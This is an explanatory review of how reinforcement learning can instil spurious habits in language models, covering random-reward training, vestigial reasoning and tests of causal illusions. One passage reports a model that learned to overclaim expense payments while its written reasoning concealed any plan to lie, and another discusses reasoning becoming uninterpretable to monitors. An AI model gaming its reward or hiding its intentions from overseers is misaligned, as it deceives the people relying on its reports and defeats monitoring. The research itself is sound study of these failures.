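The largest increase in searches was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index tag on school maths. Because the questions were otherwise identical, the tag must have caused the extra searches. The tags had almost no effect on the model before training, and raised searches by less than two points when the training questions carried no tag. So the tags' wording wasn't enough to produce the result without the pairing in training.

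The habit survived partly because the tag never appeared on a maths question during training, so the model had no chance to learn that tagged maths needs no search. A needless search also would not have reduced its reward as long as the final answer was correct. Accuracy on school maths was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the habit. The answer-format tag lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

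### Why searches but not Python?

Yang and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment. They added tags that suggest code, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths questions, and looked for unneeded Python on factual ones. They found no clear effect. One of these tags raised Python use by about five points on one set of factual questions, but it raised it nearly as much in a model trained without tags.

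They explain the difference by how well the model learned each task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. If searching earns more and more reward, training strengthens it, and a tag that is always present can become part of what triggers a search. If running Python earns no extra reward, training does little to strengthen it, so the tag has little chance of becoming a trigger. On this account, an agent becomes more open to false cues for a tool as it gets better at using that tool.

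The tag's meaning matters too. When Yang and colleagues put the code-like tags on the factual questions, which the model learned well, unneeded searches rose by at most 3.5 points. When they put the search-like tags on the maths questions, no clear habit formed. A habit therefore seems to form only when the model has learned the tool well and the tag's meaning suits that tool. Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons also took up some behaviours much more readily than others.

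The evidence that meaning matters is stronger than the evidence that competence does, because the swap changed the tags but kept the factual task the same. Competence was never varied separately. Factual questions differ from maths, and searching differs from running code, in many ways besides how much the model improved. A fairer test would be to train the model on easier maths, where it would learn to use Python effectively.

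Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-format tag went with factual questions. This table gives the rise in searches on harder maths, in percentage points:

| Share of tagged training questions that were factual | Rise in searches |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The habit seems to appear between 70% and 80%. But each row comes from a single training run, so a different seed might move the threshold or turn the jump into a gradual rise. Yang and colleagues tested the threshold with only this tag, and say it may not hold for others. The evidence for the main effect is stronger, because three runs with different tags all showed it on both sets of maths questions. All the runs used one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only 30 steps of training.

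### A penalty for needless searches

To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge, for every use of a tool, whether a competent model could have answered without it. If so, the agent lost 0.5 in reward, while a correct answer earned it 1. The tags then raised searches on maths by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on maths did not fall overall.

No maths question in training had the tag, so the penalty can't have worked by punishing searches that the tag caused on maths questions. It must have changed the agent's searching more generally. The agent may have learned to judge from the question whether it needs a search, as Yang and colleagues wanted, or it may have become more reluctant to search in general. Their results for this reward can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only maths, where never searching is a good policy. Comparing how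 often the agent searches on factual questions when it does and doesn't already know the answer could distinguish them.

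## What does reinforcement learning do to language models when the reward is uninformative?

The model that searched the web whenever it saw an irrelevant tag was rewarded only for its final answer, so a needless search usually did not lower its reward. Much of the training that teaches language models to solve maths problems also rewards only the final answer. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker compares the model's answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. That reward does not show which parts of a long answer helped. Researchers have also trained models on rewards decided by a coin toss, which carry no information at all, and one of those models then scored much higher on a maths test.

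### One score for a whole answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and each token counts as an action. A widely used training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It then gives each answer a credit:

credit = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

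*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that every token in an answer receives the same credit. Positive credit makes those tokens more likely in the same context, and negative credit makes them less likely. If all the answers in a group have the same score, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and four are right. The scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each token in a right answer gets a credit of +1 and each token in a wrong one gets −1. The filler phrase "let me think about this carefully" appears in three of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Each token in the phrase therefore gets a net credit of 3 − 1 = +2, even though the phrase did not help.

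This happens often. If the phrase turns up at random in four of the eight answers, it gains 2 or more in credit on about one question in four, and loses 2 or more equally often. Over many questions, the gains and losses cancel. After 1,000, the phrase's average credit per question would typically be within about 0.05 of zero.

Errors in credit don't cancel out if a phrase tends to appear with right answers for some other reason. A model might write "let me think about this carefully" mostly when it is about to use a method that works. The phrase then gets credit along with the method across many questions, and more training strengthens it. GRPO does remove one source of false credit. It compares only answers to the same question, so a phrase gains nothing just from being common on easy questions.

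### Random rewards and a higher test score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with GRPO. Most of the rewards had little or nothing to do with the right answer. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
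|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss are noncontingent, and they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. In other model families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, performance stayed about level or got worse under random rewards.

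Shao and colleagues reject the explanation that random rewards help because most of the rewarded answers are right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it penalises the answers that score below average, and when rewards are random, most of those answers would be right too.

Part of the gain from random rewards seems to come from a change in how the model writes. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program in 65% of its answers and then wrote down what the program would output, although it had no means of running it. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this switch alone would have raised the test score to about 59%, which accounts for roughly 10 of the 21.4 points gained, so something else must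 have improved too.

When Shao and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, while the scores of the Llama and OLMo models they tested fell. Code therefore does seem to help this model. In another experiment, they withheld the reward from any answer that contained the word "python". The reward for boxed answers then stopped helping, but the reward for particular wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so writing more code is not the only way the score can rise.

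### How clipping could favour old habits

Random credit averages to zero, so it should not push the model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues propose that the direction comes from clipping, a safety feature of GRPO.

The program makes several updates from each batch of answers. In their set-up, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and the program made eight updates, each based on 128 answers. Clipping keeps these updates from moving the model too far. For each token, the program divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer. It ignores a token with positive credit once this ratio is above 1.2, and a token with negative credit once the ratio is below 0.8. With random rewards, this has the following effects:

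1. Between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes are both active, and on average they cancel.
2. Above 1.2, only the downward pushes remain, so the average push is down.
3. Below 0.8, only the upward pushes remain, so the average push is up.
4. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible. Clipping can therefore push it up but never down.
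5. A token that starts at 0.02 passes the upper limit at 0.024, so clipping soon stops it from rising.

Over many batches, the model should more strongly favour the tokens it already favoured. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed about level without it.

This differs from Skinner's account, in which accidental reward gave each pigeon its own ritual. GRPO's group average cancels out accidental credit over many answers, but the algorithm still pushes the model towards what it already does most. This bias should make every run drift the same way. The effect is closer to what Timberlake and Lucas saw when free food brought out food-searching behaviour their pigeons already had.

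Writing code also differs from a pigeon's turn or hop because it is useful. ΔP is zero for code and the training reward, but 0.609 − 0.280 = 0.33 for code and a right answer, although the random rewards did not depend on right answers. The benefit is a matter of luck, because the same training would entrench a bad habit in another model. A fine-tuned OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without.

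### Is clipping the real cause?

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. But results varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs still reached high scores. In the 2025 version of their paper, they offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation.

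Chen and colleagues disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often improved when clipping was off and sometimes fell when it was on. They also calculate that, at these settings, the ordinary part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks. With random rewards, the ordinary part averages zero, so its total over n updates grows only in proportion to √n. A correction that always pointed the same way would have a total that grows in proportion to n, so even at a seventeenth of the size it would catch up after about 290 (17²) updates. This doesn't show that clipping is the cause, because the true ratio may be far higher than 17 and the correction may not always point the same way. The runs that improved without clipping are the stronger evidence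 against clipping as the cause.

Chen and colleagues agree that clipping concentrates the model on fewer kinds of answer, but they deny that this alone raises scores. When they trained the same model on harder problems, it became more concentrated, but its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They define the expected damage as the credit that right answers would earn from correct rewards but lose under random ones. If n of G answers are right, this is n(G − n)/G. For 16 answers, the damage is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if either two or fourteen are, so a weak model can lose as little as a strong one. The formula may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but a smaller loss does not explain why their scores rise.

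Comparing algorithms gives clearer evidence that GRPO itself is biased. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues report that under random rewards, scores stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower them considerably. They also tested GRPO on a simple choice between options, without a language model. It favoured options that were more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not. Clipping may not be the only source of such a bias. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) traces another to how group-based methods weight their groups.

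### Had the model seen the test?

Another objection is that the MATH-500 test problems and their solutions may have been in Qwen's pretraining data. To check this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model exactly completed any problem from a set released after Qwen.

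Wu and colleagues then randomly generated long arithmetic expressions, so the test could not have leaked into Qwen's earlier training data. Training on these expressions with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards had only helped Qwen recall answers it had memorised.

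However, their two sets of problems differ in more than leakage. Random arithmetic takes many exact calculations and little choice of method, so a model that mainly needs to pick a better method has less to gain there. The 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American school maths contest, allow a fairer comparison because they have the same format and the 2025 exam appeared after the models' training data ended. The table combines leakage figures from Wu and colleagues with gains measured by Shao and colleagues.

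| Test | Problems Qwen completed exactly from the first 60% | Gain from random rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | Between −0.4 and 4.5 |

(The range in the last row covers all rewards other than correct answers.) The gain shrinks as the leakage does, which supports Wu and colleagues. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points is about three problems.

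Chen and colleagues argue that leakage can't be the whole explanation. They used random rewards without clipping to train a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training collapsed. A smaller Qwen maths model may also have seen the test but did not gain in the same way, which suggests that leakage alone isn't enough to produce the effect. The Llama result doesn't show that the effect can occur without leakage, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both the model's base version and the stronger model had seen MATH-500.

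*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition assumes that any improvement is recall, so the study can show how recall might work but not how much of the gain comes from it.

### What is left of the result

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without its official chat template, the standard text wrapped around a question. Training on random rewards mostly raised the model's score to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that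 reinforcement learning should at least beat what ordinary prompting can get from the same model before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also found that random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, so the measurement has held up. The claim that such rewards can bring out a real but unused ability is much less certain. The score would rise if the model recalled leaked answers, switched to code or better matched the expected format, and no experiment so far has measured how much each contributes. *Mirage or Method?* finds that such effects depend on whether the model could already solve the task in some attempts, which fits all three explanations.

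In its version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers who propose a new reward also train a model on a spurious one. This is the noncontingent control from the animal experiments. If random rewards raise the score by 21 points and a new reward raises it by 25, the new reward can account for only about four of those points.

### Reasoning that does no work

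Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and GRPO gives all of that text the same credit as the answer, so some of it may survive training even if it doesn't contribute to the answer. According to the vestigial reasoning hypothesis, such text is like a vestigial organ. It was associated with reward at some point in training, and nothing has since removed it.

Researchers explored this with a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Its reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving applicants who mention that they are Canadian. On the hypothesis, the useless text arises as follows:

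1. The model writes a few sentences about income and debts, and happens to approve a Canadian.
2. The reward strengthens the approval and the sentences alike.
3. The model learns to respond to nationality directly, without writing anything about it.
4. It now follows the rule every time, so all its answers to an application earn the same reward. Under GRPO their credit is then zero, and the sentences about income stay.

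The trained model's decisions agreed with the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, agreement fell to 73.6% in one version of the test and 81.3% in another. If a model that ignored the rule would agree half the time, the trained model kept about 48% and 63% of its above-chance agreement.

So the model could apply much of the rule without writing anything. The hypothesis also assumes that the rest of the drop occurred because the model had never had to answer immediately in training, but this is a conjecture. The drop could equally mean that some of the reasoning affected the decisions. A better test would replace the reasoning with that from an application that differs only in nationality. If the decision still follows the applicant's own nationality, the content of the reasoning doesn't affect it.

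In one case, described in an informal report, the content of a model's written reasoning seems not to have mattered. The model filed expense claims and earned more reward for larger payments, but lost reward if it wrote that it planned to lie. It learned to overclaim while its written reasoning showed no plan to lie. It still overclaimed when the experimenter scrambled or deleted that reasoning. The report gives no figures, so it shows only that this can happen.

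The hypothesis may also explain why, in some versions of the loan task, the trained model mentioned the fact behind its decisions less often than it had before training. If the hidden rule is to approve people with a negative income, a model that discusses income will usually conclude that it should reject them, so reasoning that avoids the subject earns more reward. The researchers measured this change, but the explanation for it is a guess.

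### Would a length penalty remove it?

An obvious objection is that engineers could penalize the model for length. Useless text would then lower its reward. A similar penalty, for needless tool use, removed the web searches that irrelevant tags had triggered.

GRPO would amplify even a small penalty on length. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right, and four contain a useless sentence of 20 tokens. Without a penalty, all the credits are zero. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, those four answers score 0.02 less than the others. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 gives credits of −1 and +1, as large as the credits for wrong and right answers in the first example. The useless sentence gets a net credit of −4 across the four answers that contain it.

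The objection therefore limits the hypothesis to training without such a penalty, which is how some well-known reasoning models were trained. A penalty also has drawbacks. In the loan task, it would probably teach the model to write nothing, and people who monitor the model would lose what may be a useful record of how it once made decisions. It might also push a model to pack its reasoning into a few words that people can't interpret, although others reply that shorter text leaves less room to hide anything. Both sides base their arguments on how training works, not on measurements.

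### One token in ten thousand

Rewarding a whole answer can also reinforce small mistakes within it. In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) study "spurious tokens", which add almost nothing to a correct answer but receive full credit for it. They look for tokens in correct answers that had a very low probability when the model was confident about what should come next. In one example, the model produced a token with a probability of 0.0003% when the most likely token had a probability of 88%.

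Such slips get large updates because the policy-gradient update includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.1 for an expected token with a probability of 0.9, but almost 1 for a rare slip. Liu and colleagues recorded a much smaller difference than this example suggests. At points where the model was unsure, updates for spurious tokens were about 17% larger than those for likely tokens.

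Their remedy is to ignore these tokens in right answers, which affects about 0.01% of all tokens. Training still penalises the same slips in wrong answers, so it can make them rarer but no longer reinforces them. Across six maths tests and three sizes of Qwen model, this raised performance by an average of 7.13% over three other training methods and made training more stable.

The improvement is good evidence that these updates do harm. It is weaker evidence that the tokens were useless, because Liu and colleagues select them by probability and confidence and do not test whether removing each one changes the answer. They also did not need to show that any particular mistake had become a habit, because a large update in a random direction can destabilise a model even if its next mistake is a different one.

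## Do language models fail the tests on which people see false causes?

A language model could learn a false causal belief through training on rewards. It could also infer one from evidence in its prompt, as people did when they read the records of the useless headache drug. Researchers have given language models several tests of this second kind. Most of these tests don't reward the model's answers, so they can reveal a false belief but not a superstitious habit.

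### Records of a useless drug

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 sets of medical records, each with 20 to 100 patients and a ΔP of zero. In most prompts, the model had to imagine being a doctor with an unproven medicine. It saw who had taken the medicine and who had recovered, and rated the medicine from 0 to 100, where 0 was again the correct answer. These are the results for three models from 2024, with ten runs per set:

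| Model | Average rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The main text gives medians of 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini and 45 for Gemini, but the appendix gives 75 and 50. The appendix also reports the same averages and standard deviations, to two decimal places, for the ten runs with random sampling as for a single run without it, which looks like a copying error. Another run at the models' default settings gave similar averages, so the ranking of the models is probably sound.

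Knowledge of real drugs doesn't explain the high ratings. Some of the records concerned paracetamol and fever, where a doctor could reasonably trust earlier evidence over a short list of patients, but the models rated invented medicines such as "Glimber" just as high, if anything slightly higher.

A more serious problem is that the models may have answered a different question. The prompt asked for a number without any explanation. A model that reported only the share of treated patients who recovered would be using half of ΔP, and would give a high rating whenever recovery was common. It's hard to tell how common recovery was, because the paper gives two versions of the same example. In the example as printed, 13 of 26 treated patients and 3 of 6 untreated patients recovered. In the paper's summary of it, 13 of 16 patients recovered in each group. ΔP is zero in both versions, but the recovery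 rate among treated patients is 50% in the first and 81% in the second.

Testing models on drugs that work would help settle this. Suppose 80% of treated patients recover in each of two sets of records, but 80% of untreated patients recover in the first set and 20% in the second. A model that uses only the data on treated patients would rate both drugs the same, while one that compares the groups but overrates useless drugs would rate the second drug higher. Carro and colleagues used only useless drugs, and they suggest adding positive and negative contingencies in future work.

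They also had no human participants to compare with, and they suspect that the models may avoid extreme answers. As with people, avoiding extremes raises the average because zero is at the end of the scale. A model that answered 50 whenever it was unsure would seem to have a strong illusion, and according to the appendix, 50 was the median answer for both Claude and Gemini. The order of the patients may matter too. The printed example begins with 13 treated patients who recovered and ends with the 13 who did not.

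### Headlines and broken mirrors

An earlier version of the study, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), also tested the same models in two other ways. In one test, the models wrote news headlines for 1,000 research summaries that reported meaningless correlations. In the role of a journalist, GPT-4o-Mini made a causal claim in 35.4% of headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. Earlier research had found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. GPT-4o-Mini wrote slightly more causal headlines when a summary warned that correlation does not imply causation than when the summary used causal language. However, headlines are meant to attract readers, so a causal headline is weak evidence that the model would judge the link causal if asked directly.

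The other test used 100 superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Each prompt told the stories of two believers. The first story implied that the bad luck had begun before the supposed cause, and the second suggested a more ordinary explanation. The model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the outcome was given the cause. The average ratings were 57.0 for GPT-4o-Mini, 27.3 for Claude and 13.7 for Gemini.

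Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as an illusion, but this standard is too strict. Someone may well have some bad luck whether or not they break a mirror. To detect a causal illusion, the researchers would need to ask about both cases and subtract one rating from the other.

### Choosing the group with more reports

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. The newest was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

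In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals and chose which of two groups they would like a teammate from. The statements described 18 good and 8 bad acts by one group, and 9 good and 4 bad acts by the other. The proportion of good acts was the same, but one group had twice as many statements. In the second task, participants read 16 good and 8 bad reports on one company and 8 good and 4 bad on another, and chose which to invest in. In the third task, they rated how much two events might be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 labelled "uncertain".

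| | Chose the animal group with fewer reports | Chose the company with fewer reports | Average rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Average of all nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that most of the models infer false patterns more readily than people do. OpenAI's newer models were not consistently closer to the neutral answers than its older ones. GPT-5.2 chose almost evenly between the companies, but in the third task it gave higher ratings than any of its predecessors. Asking models to think step by step helped somewhat, though on average they still chose the less-reported animal group 20 percentage points less often than people did.

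### Is that choice a mistake?

In the first two tasks, Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral answer, and a clear preference for the group with more reports as a sign of a false pattern. But always choosing that group can be correct. Consider a learner that starts out thinking every proportion of good acts equally likely. By Bayes' rule, it estimates the proportion as (good acts + 1)/(all acts + 2):

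- for the group with more reports, 19/28 = 0.679
- for the group with fewer reports, 10/15 = 0.667.

The first estimate is higher because more evidence moves the learner further from its starting expectation of one half. The difference is tiny, but a learner trying to choose the best teammate should act on it every time. By this standard the models did better than the people, choosing the group with more reports 85% of the time, compared with 54%. For the companies, the first estimate is also higher, at 17/26 (0.654) compared with 9/14 (0.643).

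The answer reverses if the learner starts by expecting 80% of acts to be good. More evidence of a 69% rate then lowers its estimate further, so it should choose the group with fewer reports. And if it considers the groups equal, it loses nothing by always choosing the same one. The instructions for the animal task also told participants there was no right or wrong answer.

Further tests by Mai and colleagues on four models partly answer this objection. In one, the group with more reports had a slightly lower share of good acts, with 16 good and 8 bad against 9 good and 4 bad in the other group. The Bayesian learner's estimates are then 0.654 and 0.667, so it should switch to the group with fewer reports. In another, both groups had 13 reports, but one had 9 good acts and the other had 7.

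| Model | Same proportion: chose the group with more reports | Slightly worse proportion: still chose the group with more reports | Equal number of reports: chose the better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 71% |
| Llama 8B | 83% | 72% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| *Bayesian's estimated advantage for that group* | *0.012* | *−0.013* | *0.133* |

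The middle column alone doesn't prove an error. A learner that starts as if it had already seen three good and three bad acts from each group would estimate 19/30 (0.633) for the group with more reports and 12/19 (0.632) for the other, so it would still choose the first.

The last column is harder to explain. The better group's advantage is about eleven times as large there as in the first column, yet no model chose that group more consistently. A learner whose starting expectation is centred on one half would see a larger advantage in the first column only if it gave that expectation more weight than 104 observed acts. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also favoured one group when both had equally many and equally good reports, choosing it 63% and 59% of the time, which may explain part of the pattern. Even so, the models seem to give the number of reports more weight than a sensible learner would. This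 conclusion rests on comparing the tests with one another, not on how far each choice rate is from 50%.

### Suspicious coincidences

The third task has a similar problem. In one of its two stories, the families of three competing construction company owners all stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. Mai and colleagues treat "uncertain" as the correct answer, but the story might justify suspicion. Suppose 5% of such companies collude, colluding companies produce events like these half the time, and companies that don't collude produce them 1% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives a 72% chance of collusion, so "somewhat likely" (5 on the scale) would be reasonable.

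Changing the evidence gives a better test. The same four models gave average ratings of about 2.6 when the timing undermined the suspected connection, which in one story meant that the companies had set their prices before the visits. When records proved a connection, the averages were between 6.6 and 7.0, so the models did respond to evidence. But GPT-5.2 rated the original stories almost as highly as the versions with proof, at 6.24 and 6.98. Qwen2.5 distinguished them much more clearly, at 4.58 and 6.70. Averages were similar for eight further stories, so the high ratings do not depend on the details of the first two.

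### An intervention on internal features

Mai and colleagues looked for the source of these answers in three open models using sparse autoencoders. These are networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They first added a reminder to the prompt and recorded how each feature changed. In the group tasks, the reminder was to compare proportions and ignore totals, and it included an example of two groups with equal proportions. They then removed the reminder and added the ten largest changes directly to the model's internal activity.

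In all three models, this made the choice of animal group more even and lowered the ratings of connection. For Llama, they also tried several comparisons:

| Change to Llama's internal activity | Chose the animal group with fewer reports | Rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5.94 |
| The ten features that changed most | 35% | 4.48 |
| Ten features picked at random | 29% | 5.31 |
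| A random change of the same overall size | 15% | 5.88 |
| The ten features that changed most, reversed | 19% | 5.98 |

Shifting the random features the way the reminder had shifted them produced two thirds of the effect on the group choice and about 40% of the effect on the ratings. If the ten main features controlled the preference, reversing them should have strengthened it, but doing so had almost no effect on the answers that remained usable. The reminder's influence therefore seems to be spread across many features. The experiment shows that researchers can change these answers by altering features inside the model, but it doesn't identify a particular mechanism behind them.

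The intervention might also make a model more cautious in general. Researchers could check this by applying the intervention to the stories with proof of a connection. If it lowered those ratings just as much, the model would see fewer false connections but underrate real ones.

### Learning from rewards listed in a prompt

A language model can also learn from reward through in-context learning, without any change to its network, if the prompt lists its past choices and the reward that followed each one. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, on the symbol-pair task that Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues had given to people. For the model, they replaced the symbols with slot machines in four imaginary casinos, and each machine paid half a dollar or nothing.

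The learning rates that best fitted Claude's choices were 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad news. The rates found in people were much closer together, at 0.36 and 0.22. A learner with Claude's rates would value a machine that paid a quarter of the time as if it paid about 74% of the time. When the prompt also listed what the other machine would have paid, Claude showed the same confirmation bias as people.

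The wording of the prompt made a difference. In another task, the record used "you played" for some plays and "someone else played" for others. Claude's fitted learning rates for its own plays were 0.35 for good news and 0.08 for bad, but a single rate for both best described its learning from the other player's results.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small networks from scratch on the same kinds of task, with payout rates drawn at random. Such training tends to produce nearly ideal Bayesian learners. The networks earned more than Claude or the people did, but their fitted learning rates were lopsided in the same ways. Schubert and colleagues take this as evidence that lopsided updating is rational in these tasks.

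It could also mean that the fitted rates are misleading. A good learner may stick with its choice after one loss because it has seen many wins, and fitting an equation with two fixed rates may make this look like indifference to bad news. The equations that Schubert and colleagues compared also had no term for perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome, which can look like confirmation bias. They acknowledge that some other process could produce the pattern, so it is unclear whether Claude overestimated the machines it played.

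### Good only by comparison

Another kind of experiment can reveal a false ranking without fitted learning rates. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, had four models learn about slot machines in fixed pairs, then choose between machines from different pairs. In one of the five tasks, the paired machines paid an average of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36.

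A learner that judges each machine only against the other in its pair will wrongly choose the $18 machine over the $33 one. There are 16 ways to match the better machine of one pair with the worse machine of the same or another pair, and the better machine of its pair pays more in 10 of them (62.5%). The models chose the better machine of its pair 72.1% of the time, and 92.6% when the prompt also stated how the two payouts compared in each round.

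This kind of bias appeared in two of the five tasks with the plain record and in four with the added comparisons. The comparisons raised the models' accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it on the later choices from 77.1% to 73.4%. People show the same trade-off. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found the bias in a single task. According to Hayes and colleagues, telling the models in that study to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing almost eliminated the bias. The models therefore had enough information to rank the machines correctly, but did not always use it.

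### Human text, later training or the prompt?

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning. Either stage could produce these biases, and so could the way a prompt presents the evidence.

Carro and colleagues expected models to copy biases that appear in human writing, such as exaggerated headlines, but not those that people acquire only through direct experience. They also expected the models to do well on the medical records, because the prompt listed every case and language models can process large amounts of data. The results surprised them. Human text may still have contributed to the results, since people also write about remedies that seemed to work. But at least one bias described here can arise without it. Schubert and colleagues' small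 networks showed the lopsided pattern after learning only from reward on slot-machine tasks.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a case study of where cognitive biases in language models come from, concludes that they originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them. Hayes and colleagues provide some evidence that fine-tuning isn't essential. They gave the task with the four pairs to Gemma 7B, a model with pretraining only. It chose the better machine of a pair 61% of the time with the plain record, close to the ideal 62.5%, and 91% of the time with the added comparisons. Pretraining was enough to make this bias possible, but it appeared only when the prompt included the comparisons.

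Fine-tuning can also matter a great deal. Two of the models that Mai and colleagues tested belong to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama family. Meta's own instruction-following version gave the suspicious coincidences an average rating of 5.94, while a version that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model gave them 4.14. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two may not have started from exactly the same pretrained network.

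A cleaner experiment would fine-tune each of two pretrained models on each of two datasets, and repeat all four combinations with several random seeds. Models with the same pretrained network would be most alike in a bias if it came from pretraining, while models with the same fine-tuning data would be most alike if it came from fine-tuning.

That design would still not separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of the rest of fine-tuning. To do so, researchers could give the medical records to the same model just before and just after its training on rewards, and include both drugs that work and drugs that don't. Training on rewards would have strengthened the illusion if the ratings rose only for the useless drugs, whereas an equal rise for both kinds would mean that the model had come to give higher ratings in general.

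## When does a learner gain by treating coincidence as cause?

A noisy learner can collect more reward by giving extra weight to outcomes that confirm its choices, even though this distorts its estimates. A learner can also gain by reacting to causes that usually aren't there, if missing a real one does much more harm than a false alarm.

### A rustle in the grass

A mouse hears the grass rustle and has to decide whether to run. Suppose a predator is there 5% of the time. If the mouse runs, it is always safe but loses 1 unit from missed feeding. If it stays and a predator is there, it loses 100 units. A mouse that never runs loses 0.05 × 100 = 5 units per rustle on average, and one that always runs loses 1. The mouse should therefore run every time, although 95% of its runs are needless.

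Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, give a general condition for natural selection to favour treating two events as linked. Let p be the probability that the link is real, b the benefit of responding when it is, and c the cost of responding. Selection favours the response when

pb > c

They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is so large. For the mouse, b is 100 and c is 1, so the break-even probability is 1%. Just above that probability, about 99% of its runs are needless. If a predator were there half the time, half the runs would be needless. The share of needless responses is therefore largest when a link is weak but just strong enough to be worth acting on.

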